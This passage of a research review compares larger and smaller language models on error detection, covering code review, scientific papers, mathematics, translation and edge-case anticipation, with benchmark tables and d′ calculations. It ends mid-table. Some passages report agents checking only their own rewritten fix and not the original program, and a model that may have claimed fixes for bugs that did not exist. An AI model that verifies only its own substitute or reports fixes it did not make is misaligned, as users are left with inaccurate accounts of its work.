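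The closer check changes the result considerably. With the fullest prompt, the six models rejected programs originally counted as correct and proposed a fix 406 times, but only 121 of those rejections involved programs that still counted as correct after the check. The corrected false-alarm rates were 3.7% when the models gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and a fix. Programs that every reviewer accepted may still contain undiscovered faults, since Farrag mostly searched the rejected ones.

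Errors in an answer key can also cause correct answers to be counted as misses. Mahmud found six chip designs that were labeled buggy but had no fault in their logic. They had failed their tests only because of how the simulator handled timing. These six accounted for half of all the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

### Does the larger sibling catch more bugs?

Tests on short programs leave larger models almost no room to improve their hit rate, so they cannot show whether size raises it. Farrag's six reviewers caught about 99% of the buggy programs, and eleven of Mahmud's twelve models missed at most 3.5%.

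Searching a whole project for errors is much harder, and the larger model did find more errors in that task. Paina and colleagues tested three tiers of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), all at the "medium" reasoning setting.

| Model and reasoning setting | Share of key bugs found | Precision | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, medium | 7.6% | 7.0% | 2,774 | $15 |
| Terra, medium | 9.1% | 7.6% | 3,093 | $224 |
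| Sol, medium | 16.9% | 6.7% | 6,675 | $678 |
| Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 7.1% | 6,636 | $131 |

Sol found more than twice as many of the known bugs as Luna, with about the same precision. We would expect lower precision if Sol had only been flagging more code. But when Luna reasoned for longer, it matched Sol at about a fifth of the cost. Sol's advantage at the medium setting may therefore come from searching more thoroughly rather than from recognising bugs that Luna could not. The test included no code known to be free of bugs, so it does not establish how well either model separates sound code from flawed code.

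### False alarms, and the defects behind them

Sibling models differ most clearly in false alarms. Farrag added Claude Opus 5.5, the higher-tier sibling of Claude Haiku 5.5, and Qwen 3.7 Plus, which Farrag treats as the stronger sibling of Qwen 3.8 Flash despite their different version numbers. The table shows how often each model rejected programs labelled correct when it also had to explain and fix the code, and how much higher that rate was than when it gave only a verdict.

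| Model | False alarms, fullest prompt | Rise from verdict alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.6% | 7.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 9.4% | 2.1 points |

At face value, this is strong evidence that the larger models detect errors better. If Haiku and Opus both caught 99% of the buggy programs, d′ would be about 3.2 for Haiku and 4.1 for Opus.

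However, these rates rely on the key in which 79 of the 424 programs marked "correct" are defective. A perfect reviewer would have rejected all 79 and so had a false-alarm rate of 18.6%. Opus rejected 3.8%, or about 16 programs. Even if all 16 were defective, Opus accepted at least 63 programs with a proven defect. If we exclude the 29 that fail only at a numeric limit, Opus still accepted at least 34 of the other 50. By the same arithmetic, Qwen 3.7 Plus accepted at least 39 of the 79.

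The six original reviewers rejected the defective programs about 60% of the time. That comparison is unfair to Opus, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that those six had rejected. But part of Opus's low false-alarm rate must come from accepting code with real faults. Opus may have missed the faults, or it may have seen that a short exercise breaks on enormous numbers and sensibly decided that this didn't matter. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone, so these results don't show that Opus is better at detecting subtle errors, and they may even suggest that it is worse.

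A more capable model does not always raise fewer false alarms. Farrag also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to execute code. It accepted none of 157 buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones, or 18.2%, about twice the average rate for the six reviewers without tools. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it used commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and then ran only the fix, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken. Some of the 26 rejections may have been justified, and the agent differed from the other reviewers in its tools as well as its model, so the result suggests caution about high-tier models but does not measure the effect of size.

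Mahmud's test allows a cleaner comparison within one model family, between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Each of its 114 pairs has a correct and a buggy design for the same specification, and Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulation. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs and missed two bugs, while GPT-4.1 mini rejected 53.5% and missed three. These results give d′ values of 1.89 and 1.85, which are not meaningfully different.

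Release mattered more than tier in the same test. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a higher-tier model from an older release, rejected 11.4%.

### How much the prompt matters

In Farrag's figures, only the Qwen pair gives any real sign that larger models are less sensitive to the wording of the request. Comparing rises in percentage points can mislead when two models start from very different rates. Haiku's false alarms rose by more points, from 10.8% to 18.6%, but Opus's doubled, from about 1.9% to 3.8%. The z function from the formula for d′ gives a fairer comparison because it measures how far each model's threshold moved. On that scale, Opus moved by 0.30 and Haiku by 0.34, so they were about equally sensitive, while Qwen 3.7 Plus moved by 0.14 and Qwen 3.8 Flash by 0.38.

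Whether a model gives its reasoning before or after its verdict can matter more than its size. Mahmud's usual prompt asked for a verdict and then a reason, while a second prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a verdict.

| Model and prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict first | 98.2% | 58.8% | 1.89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, verdict first | 97.4% | 53.5% | 1.85 |
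| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 91.2% | 19.3% | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 86.0% | 18.4% | 1.98 |

Reasoning before giving a verdict cut false alarms by 35 to 40 points, but both models also missed more bugs. Most of the change came from the models flagging code less readily. They also got modestly better at telling buggy code from correct code, with a larger gain for GPT-4.1. Mahmud also tried telling the models to trace the code step by step after giving their verdict. That roughly tripled the length of the answers without improving them, because the models rarely changed a verdict they had already given.

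For this pair, the prompt changed the false-alarm rate about seven times as much as the choice of model did. A programmer who gave one prompt to GPT-4.1 and the other to GPT-4.1 mini would see a large difference between the models, but which one raised more false alarms would depend on which prompt each received.

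## Tests with known errors in papers, mathematics and translation

Tests outside programming need experts to decide which items are flawed, or testers who insert the errors themselves, because a complaint about a legal argument or a translation can't be checked by running code.

### The low hit rates of 2024

Models once did badly on ReaLMistake, an early benchmark for error detection. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B write maths problems to a specification, check claims against evidence, and decide whether factual questions could be answered. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the 900 responses as sound or flawed, and twelve models judged the same responses.

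Even the best models missed most of the errors. GPT-4 flagged 6.8% of its own flawed fact-checks, although it never flagged a sound one. Claude 3 Opus flagged 38.6% of the same errors, and human experts caught 95.5% in a sample. On GPT-4's responses, stronger models were generally right more often when they flagged an error, but they caught fewer errors.

Part of the problem was a strict threshold for flagging errors. On GPT-4's maths problems, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 caught 50% of the errors and the 72-billion version caught only 23%. Their precision implies false-alarm rates of roughly 24% and 8%, which gives both models a d′ of about 0.7. The larger model flagged fewer problems but was no worse at telling sound problems from flawed ones. With Llama 2, the 13-billion model performed at chance, while the 70-billion model reached a d′ of about 0.8. On the other two tasks, all four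 models were close to chance.

These models are now obsolete, and hit rates have risen a great deal since, especially among models that reason at length before they answer.

### Noticing an error and naming it

A year later, in *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested five newer models on correct and flawed solutions that experts had checked. The five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar.

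The most useful comparison is between o3-mini and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models whose sizes have not been published. o3-mini belongs to a small, inexpensive tier but reasons at length, while GPT-4o is a full-sized model that answers directly. The paper counts correct solutions as positives, so the table converts its figures into hits and false alarms.

| Material | GPT-4o: hits / false alarms | d′ | o3-mini: hits / false alarms | d′ |
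|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and related subjects | 82% / 29% | 1.5 | 99% / 23% | 3.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 75% / 34% | 1.1 | 96% / 45% | 1.9 |
| Programs | 58% / 18% | 1.1 | 98% / 4% | 3.8 |
| Medical exam questions | 48% / 2% | 2.1 | 78% / 0% | 3.2 |
| Surgery, by sentence | 77% / 5% | 2.4 | 85% / 6% | 2.6 |
| Lojban, by sentence | 75% / 17% | 1.6 | 90% / 33% | 1.7 |
| Law, by sentence | 56% / 4% | 1.9 | 49% / 8% | 1.4 |

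o3-mini separated flawed from correct work better everywhere except in law, so a higher tier clearly isn't necessary for better detection. The size of its lead may be misleading, though. Recchia and colleagues chose the flawed programs because an earlier GPT-4 had failed to notice their bugs, and they chose medical questions that another GPT-4 version had mostly got wrong. If GPT-4o inherited some of the same blind spots, the selection worked against it. The result for law is also uncertain, because all the legal sentences come from arguments about just ten questions.

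A model can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. On graduate-level science, GPT-4o rejected 75% of the flawed solutions but found the error experts had identified in only 41%. For o3-mini the figures were 96% and 62%. Some of these mismatches reflect reasonable disagreement about which step goes wrong first. Even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side agreed with the experts only 74% of the time. Still, a test that records only whether the model rejected the solution will count some lucky guesses as correct.

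The hardest task used explanations that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 24% of them, and a second human annotator matched the first in 26%. Both people and models seem to check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion.

### Errors inserted into scientific papers

A scientific paper has far more text in which an error can go unnoticed. For the benchmark *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. Five models then each listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, starting with the most serious. A model succeeded if any of its passages contained the inserted error.

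| Model | Found with first passage | Found with up to ten | Average number listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 found almost twice as many errors as Gemini, but it also listed more than twice as many passages. DeepSeek did worse than Grok when the reader checked only the first passage, but much better when the reader checked them all. The benchmark has no unaltered papers as controls, so it can't show how much of GPT-5's lead comes from being better at telling errors from correct passages. The models also come from five companies, so the ranking doesn't show the effect of size.

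The scores are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues had models insert errors, then discarded any error that the same model could find again or judged too easy. Only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had inserted survived this filtering. A score of 39.1% therefore measures performance on errors that one strong model had already missed, and is weak evidence of performance on ordinary mistakes.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) examines how much the instructions matter. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicted something left in the paper, so a careful reader could find it. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters and Pixtral Large with 124 billion, reviewed the papers with and without their figures.

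When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. An added instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

| Model and material | Ordinary review | Told to cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Pixtral, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
| Pixtral, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

The instruction added about 10 points on average, while using Pixtral instead of Qwen added about 7. Qwen with the instruction also scored higher than Pixtral without it.

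The two models differed much more on particular kinds of error than on average. Some of the inserted errors made statistical claims invalid, such as calling a result significant with a p-value of 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. In ordinary reviews of the text alone, Pixtral caught 67% of these and Qwen 28%. When the abstract gave a different number from the results, Pixtral caught the error 36% of the time and Qwen 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising.

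Pixtral's lead doesn't establish an effect of size, because the models come from different developers. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had found them, which may have helped it. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92%, so biased judging probably explains little of the gap, but that check can't rule out an advantage from having proposed the errors. The prompt that produced the gain named comparisons that would expose many of the errors, such as checking the abstract against the tables. A user who doesn't know what is wrong with a paper may write a less helpful prompt. The study also reports no false-alarm rates for the two prompts, so some of the gain may come from a lower threshold for reporting errors.

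### Mathematics, one step at a time

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test of size because it includes several models from the same family. It contains 3,400 worked solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The model must identify the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, whereas the F1 in the code-review tests combined precision and recall.

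| Model | School arithmetic | Hardest olympiad set | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 69.3 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 65.6 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |

The largest Qwen2.5 model scored nearly twice as high as the smallest. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1, which scored 5.1 with 8 billion parameters and 52.7 with 70 billion. But the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did slightly worse than the 14-billion-parameter one on all four sets.

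Training mattered about as much as size. QwQ-32B-Preview, which its developer trained to reason at length, scored 22 points higher than the Qwen2.5 model with the same 32 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math to check solutions, using human judgements of individual steps. It scored 56.5, compared with 19.9 for the ordinary version and 45.5 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

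A low score can also reflect a badly placed threshold. If the test did not require locating the error, a model with a d′ of 1.5 would score 77 when it was equally accurate on flawed and correct solutions. If it lowered its threshold for flagging errors until it caught 95% of the flawed solutions, it would accept only 44% of the correct ones and score 60. Some of the gain with size may therefore come from better-placed thresholds.

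The test probably leaves out many of the subtlest errors. Up to five experts with doctoral-level training examined each solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. Checking the final answer still isn't enough to find the errors that remain, since 52% of the solutions with a correct answer in the hardest set contained a wrong step.

All these models date from 2024. In the newer *FindTheFlaws* test, o3-mini rejected 99% of flawed mathematical solutions, with a 23% false-alarm rate. A larger model therefore has almost no room to improve the hit rate, but much more room to reduce false alarms.

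### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

By 2026, the best models could expose mistakes made by the people who wrote the tests. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with hard-to-guess answers. A typical problem might take a leading specialist up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, in one attempt each and with web access.

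Astra's score was initially lower because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected their work, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

TheoPhysEval tests problem-solving, and nobody asked Astra to look for errors, but its answers exposed errors in the reference answers. Such errors are a problem for any test that relies on human answers. Suppose five of the 50 reference answers are wrong. A perfect solver would score 45, the same as a weaker solver that fails on exactly those five problems.

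A faulty answer key can even reverse the ranking of models in an error-detection test. Suppose experts have approved 100 solutions, but four contain errors they missed. A large model flags those four and one sound solution, while a small model flags three sound solutions and misses all four errors. The recorded false-alarm rates are 5% for the large model and 3% for the small one, even though the large model found more errors and wrongly flagged fewer sound solutions. Such reversals become more likely as models overtake the experts who write the keys.

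In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists first decided whether each disputed problem was well posed and had a correct reference solution. If both were true, they decided whether the model had made a mistake or the grader had rejected a valid answer. This separates several problems that a raw score combines, although, as in Farrag's test, rechecking only the disputed answers can leave other mistakes in the key. A comparison of large and small models needs to recheck both in the same way, since rechecking only the failures of the model expected to do better can only raise its score.

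### Which errors still need a larger model

In *How Small Can You Go?*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025) tested how small a model can be and still detect translation errors. They gave models with 0.35 to 1.7 billion parameters an English sentence and a German translation, and asked whether the translation seriously changed the meaning. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement with the key.

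Size clearly mattered at this scale. On SynCED-EnDe, a synthetic and curated set of translations, the Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.30 and the one with 1.7 billion scored 0.65, both with twelve worked examples in the prompt. After further training on labelled translations, the larger model scored 0.88. Its other reported scores imply that it caught about 93% of the flawed translations and wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound ones.

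On an older set from the WMT translation competitions, however, the same trained model scored only 0.39. It caught about half the serious errors and flagged 14% of the sound translations, so a model this small may be useful for a first screening at most.

Chopra and colleagues recommend Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters as the best compromise between quality and speed, but some of the figures they report for it can't be right. On SynCED-EnDe, which has 500 flawed and 500 sound translations, they give the trained model an F1 of 0.98 for the flawed translations and 0.81 for the sound ones. With an F1 of 0.98 for the flawed translations, the model can have made at most about 20 wrong verdicts in the whole set, so its F1 for the sound ones would also have to be about 0.98.

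The smallest models, with 0.35 and 0.6 billion parameters, mostly missed wrong numbers and names. Those with about 1 billion did better on these but still had trouble with subtle changes of sentiment and with paraphrases that affected safety. The 1.7-billion model performed most evenly across the categories. Chopra and colleagues suggest that numbers and names require stronger factual grounding, but someone can see that 1998 has become 1989 by comparing the two sentences, without knowing anything about either year. Models seem to need few parameters to detect local inconsistencies like this.

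The same kind of mistake is much harder to detect when the conflicting parts are far apart in the text. Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, caught only 1% of the numbers that Alharbi had changed in an abstract or introduction so that they no longer matched the results. The model could surely tell two different numbers apart if they were side by side, so it more likely failed to compare them. That would explain why an instruction to cross-check helped. For these errors, telling a model what to compare may improve detection more than choosing a larger model.

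The clearest evidence that size helps comes from tests of finding errors in long reasoning. In ProcessBench, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters within one model family added 29 points. However, training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length produced most of that gain without adding parameters, and o3-mini's results also suggest that such training helps. A small model that reasons for longer may do better than a large one that answers immediately.

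In theory, large models should have the greatest advantage on errors that take factual knowledge to detect, because storing facts takes up parameters. None of these tests measures that advantage cleanly, because none compares current models of different sizes from the same family on errors that only an obscure fact can reveal. *TheoPhysEval* provides an indirect check by running every model with and without web search. If the weaker models had mainly lacked facts, search should have helped them catch up. They did not catch up with Astra, which solved 46 problems without search and 49 with it. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 31 to 34 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 27, while GLM 5.3 fell from 26 to 21.

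The models sometimes found the right source but misapplied it. One problem required them to adapt a published five-dimensional calculation to four dimensions. With web access, Gemini and GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

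## Whether models anticipate edge cases nobody mentioned

Asking a model to look for errors hints that there are some, so testing whether it anticipates edge cases requires ordinary programming tasks with a trap that became visible only later.

Patel and colleagues found such tasks in the histories of open-source projects. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of code changes from 35 projects. In each pair, the first change achieved its purpose and the project's developers accepted it, but it also introduced a defect that the second change repaired. One pair consists of the Pytest change that didn't handle conda environments and its repair 25 days later. In half of the pairs, at least 88 days passed between the two changes.

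The model receives the project as it stood before the first change, with a description of what to do. Two sets of hidden tests then check its work. Tests from the first change check whether the model did what the description asked without breaking anything else, and tests from the second check whether its version has the defect. For the Pytest pair, the model would have to improve how Pytest recognises virtual environments, and a hidden test would check that Pytest still ignored the packages in a conda environment.

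The test is fair only if the description is neutral. If it prescribed the method that caused the defect, a model that followed it would fail, and if it mentioned conda, the model would have nothing left to anticipate. Patel and colleagues used language models to write the descriptions and to screen out any with either fault.

They report three measures:

- The resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the model passes all the tests for the first change.
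- The anticipation score is the average share of the tests for the later repair that the model passes.
- The foresight resolve rate (FRR) is the share of tasks in which the model passes both sets of tests in full.

Some of the traps require very little knowledge to avoid. All eleven models in the study failed a task to reorder two steps in a Python library that builds classes from lists of fields. Users could supply their own function to process the fields, and they often supplied a generator, which produces values one at a time and can be read only once. After the reordering, the library read the generator's output twice and got nothing the second time. Storing the values in a tuple fixes this in one line, and an experienced Python programmer would see at once why it works.

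### Larger and smaller siblings

On average, the eleven models solved 60.7% of the tasks but had an FRR of only 14.8%. The table shows the three families with more than one model from the same generation. The last column is FRR divided by the resolve rate, which is the share of solved tasks in which the model also avoided the later defect.

| Model | Resolve rate | Anticipation score | FRR | FRR ÷ resolve rate |
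|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 30.6% | 24.5% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 28.8% | 17.0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.5% | 23.9% | 15.1% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 28.0% | 16.5% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.7% | 26.4% | 7.1% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 6.1% | 33% |

The top model in each family has the highest FRR. Opus 5 has the highest of all eleven models, though it avoided the later defect in less than a third of the tasks it solved. A buyer might expect it to do better, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* advertises it as "a thoughtful and proactive model".

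Only the Qwen names state a size. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. It calls the three "capability tiers" and also "model sizes", but gives no parameter counts. Their sizes can't be inferred from their prices either. Sol cost five times as much as Luna at launch in June 2026. Five weeks later, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, which *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits to gains in efficiency. Sol then cost 25 times as much as Luna, but that doesn't mean it had become five times larger relative to Luna.

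The two Claude models were at least released close together. Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth Claude 5 release in less than two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). Patel and colleagues also ran models from the same family in the same harness and at the same effort setting.

The gap between Opus and Sonnet is 7.5 points, or 52 tasks against 36. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, a rough 95% interval is

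(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

With 212 tasks, this gives a lead of 7.5 ± 7.7 points. The results are compatible with a lead of 15 points and, barely, with no lead. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired test could be more precise. The leads are smaller in the other families. Sol leads Luna by 1.9 ± 7.2 points, and the larger Qwen model leads the smaller one by two tasks.

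### How much of the lead is ordinary task success

A model that fails the stated task gets no credit in the FRR, however many edge cases it handled, so FRR rises with general programming ability even if foresight stays the same. Opus solved 165 tasks and Sonnet 127. If Sonnet had solved as many as Opus, and still avoided the later defect in 28% of them, its FRR would have been 22.1%. Ordinary task success accounts for about 5 points of the 7.5-point gap between them. The rest comes from the difference between Opus's 32% and Sonnet's 28%, which has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Sol and Luna do not differ on this measure.

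These conditional rates also have a weakness, because each model solved a different set of tasks. Qwen3.5-397B solved only 6 of the 88 hardest tasks, while Opus solved 68. Models avoid fewer later defects on hard tasks, so the Qwen models' 33% doesn't show that they have more foresight than Sol.

Opus's advantage over Sonnet in the conditional rate comes entirely from the easiest tasks. On tasks that should take a developer less than 15 minutes, Opus avoided the later defect in 18 of the 40 it solved (45%), and Sonnet in 10 of 36 (28%). On all the longer tasks, Opus avoided it in 34 of 125 (27%) and Sonnet in 26 of 91 (29%). The numbers are small enough for this to be chance, but the results don't support the idea that the higher-tier model anticipates problems better on complicated tasks.

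Opus's lead over Sonnet was smaller on the subtler defects. Its FRR was 10.8 points higher than Sonnet's on loud defects, which raise an error, but only 5.4 points higher on silent ones, which let the program run normally but give a wrong answer. Another 35 defects needed repairs that would take a developer more than an hour. Opus solved the task and avoided the defect in one of these cases, Sonnet in two, and Sol and Luna in none.

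The anticipation score doesn't depend on solving the stated task, so a model could score well because it failed. For example, a model that never managed to change how Pytest recognises environments would not have broken Pytest's handling of conda, and so could pass the tests for the later repair. This may be why Qwen3.5-27B, which solved only 18% of the tasks, has a higher anticipation score than Sol.

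A model may also seem to anticipate an edge case when it is remembering the repair, since the repairs are public and some may have been in its training data. Patel and colleagues argue that contamination is not an issue because even the best model has an FRR below 25%. That rules out widespread memorisation, but Opus leads Sonnet by only 16 tasks. If larger models store more facts, as Li's results suggest, a few remembered repairs would be more likely to help Opus.

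### When the prompt asks for edge cases

So far there is little evidence that larger models anticipate edge cases better. The evidence is much stronger when the prompt mentions that edge cases may exist. Patel and colleagues added a warning to the task that the description might not cover everything. They instructed the model to work out the missing cases from the surrounding code before starting, while writing and again before submitting, and to stay within the requested behaviour. In a separate experiment, they used the ordinary prompt and then had the model review and repair its finished work.

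| Model and instructions | Resolve rate | FRR | FRR ÷ resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, ordinary prompt | 77.8% | 24.5% | 32% |
| Opus 5, asked for edge cases | 75.5% | 32.5% | 43% |
| Opus 5, self-review | 68.4% | 35.8% | 52% |
| Sonnet 5, ordinary prompt | 59.9% | 17.0% | 28% |
| Sonnet 5, asked for edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% | 31% |
| Sonnet 5, self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary prompt | 84.4% | 18.4% | 22% |
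| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for edge cases | 82.5% | 31.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% | 34% |

These figures come from the paper's results table, where self-review added 11.3 points to Opus's FRR and the request for edge cases added 8.0. The paper's introduction wrongly attributes the 11.3-point rise to the request. It also states that review does not raise FRR, although it did for all three models.

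When the models are asked for edge cases, Opus leads Sonnet by 18.9 ± 7.8 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. After they review their own work, it leads by 17.5 ± 8.3. Much of each lead still comes from Opus solving more tasks, but after self-review this no longer explains most of it. Among the tasks each model solved after self-review, Opus avoided the later defect in 52% and Sonnet in 32%.

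Sonnet fell from 17.0% to 13.7%, although its anticipation score rose slightly, from 28.8% to 31.9%. It solved 32 fewer of the stated tasks, so it seems to have handled a few more edge cases but did worse on the main job. The limits on each run may have contributed. Both Claude models had to stop after 250 turns, 90 minutes or $5 of use, and extra checking uses up all three.

Opus also sometimes failed the original task when asked for edge cases. One pair of changes comes from aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. The first change stopped cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early, but it also blurred the difference between releasing a connection and closing it. With the ordinary prompt, Opus took the same approach as the original developer and introduced the same defect. When asked for edge cases, it kept the two operations separate, but it also made cleanup changes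 that failed the tests for the original task.

In other runs of the experiment, five models received a description of the defect and the version of the project that contained it, so they didn't have to anticipate anything. They repaired 91.2% of the defects on average, with Opus at 91.5% and Sonnet at 86.3%. It is fairer to compare this average with the 22% to 32% of solved tasks in which Opus, Sonnet and Sol avoided the defect than with the five models' average FRR of 20%, because FRR also requires the model to complete the first and usually harder task. Since the models could write the repair, most of the failures must come from not noticing the defect or not acting on it.

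Opus's lead over Sonnet is therefore about 8 points when nobody mentions edge cases, 19 when the prompt says there may be some, and 5 when the prompt describes the defect. If this pattern is general, the main advantage of a higher tier is working out which edge cases matter once someone has asked for them. Users who habitually write "think about edge cases" would then see a bigger difference between the two models than users who never do, and their conflicting reports could both be accurate.

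One explanation is that Opus already detects more edge cases than it handles. Users dislike coding models that add unrequested behaviour, so Opus may leave an edge case alone until the prompt allows it to act. Alternatively, it may not look for edge cases until prompted. The scores can't separate these explanations, because a model that detected the conda case but didn't handle it gets the same result as one that missed it.

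The larger objection is that this comparison covers only one pair of models from the same family. Sol gained even more from the request than Opus did, but Patel and colleagues did not give the same request to Luna or Terra. Doing so would be one of the most informative additions to the study, because if Luna gained 13 points too, the ability would have little to do with tier.

Asking for edge cases may also have raised scores by leading models to guard against more things, useful or not, because the benchmark doesn't penalise needless precautions. Without a count of those precautions, there is no way to calculate a false-alarm rate or d′. The benchmark could also understate what models can do, because it includes only defects that people later found and fixed, and so gives no credit for avoiding a defect nobody has noticed yet.

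### Looking for bugs without a bug report

The prompts in three other benchmarks from 2026 mention that there are bugs to find but not what they are. This is closer to a request for edge cases than to an ordinary prompt. If higher-tier models do better mainly when asked, the gap between models in the same family should be clear on these benchmarks.

The larger Qwen models did not clearly outperform the smaller ones. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of files to review, each with at least one file containing a known bug. The Qwen3.5 models with 397, 122 and 35 billion parameters fixed all the known bugs in 6.8%, 5.8% and 5.0% of 400 tasks. On a larger set of 1,411 tasks with one recorded fix each, the figures were 6.2%, 6.0% and 5.2%. The elevenfold increase in size therefore added one percentage point on the larger set, which is within the margin of error of about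 1.7 points. On the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.3%, but those models come from different releases.

Model size made a much larger difference when Li and colleagues asked each model to write a test for every bug it claimed to have fixed. Each test had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. On the larger set, the 397-billion model wrote valid tests for all its claimed fixes in 44.6% of tasks, compared with 38.5% for the 122-billion model and 22.7% for the 35-billion model. The smallest model may have reported more bugs that didn't exist, or it may have been worse at writing tests for real ones. Either way, users would find the largest model's reports far more convincing, even though it fixed hardly any more of the known bugs.

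*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 web applications with one target bug each. The prompt named only an area of the product, such as "board sharing and membership". Sol fixed 47.0% of the target bugs, Luna 42.0% and Terra 35.0%, while GLM 5.3 fixed 43.5% and the cheaper GLM 5.3 Flash 39.5%. With 200 tasks, a gap of 5 points is well within chance. Luna's score varied by more than that, from 35.0% to 42.5%, across five harnesses. When the prompt described the bug, Sol, Terra, Luna and GLM 5.3 all fixed about 96%.

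The instructions in the prompt affected results in this test too. The usual prompt told the models to try out the application in a browser as a real user would. Without that line, Luna opened the browser in 2 of the 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6, although the browser was available. Luna's score fell by 2.5 points and GLM 5.3's by 12, to 31.5%, which was lower than its Flash version scored with the line included.

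Even models that saw a fault did not always recognise it as a bug. In Focalboard, a project management tool, a newly shared board failed to appear in the recipient's sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra all reached the screen with the empty sidebar. Fable and GLM treated it as a bug and fixed it. Astra went on to other things, and Opus wrongly concluded that the behaviour was intentional because it matched the existing tests.

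The strongest result for the higher tier comes from the least specific request. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 real bugs in 100 projects and told models to find and fix as many as possible. With the same harness and the same "extra high" effort setting, Sol fixed 4.7%, Luna 2.5% and Terra 1.5%. Terra, the middle tier, also scored below Luna in the two previous tests of these tiers, so it does not reliably perform between the other two. In this test it may have stopped early, since it took an average of 76 steps per project and Luna took 204.

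Sol fixed nearly twice as many bugs as Luna, but it may not have been twice as good at noticing them. On 20 of the projects, Lieret and colleagues varied how much the two models knew and whether they had to deal with all the bugs in one run.

| What the model received | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|
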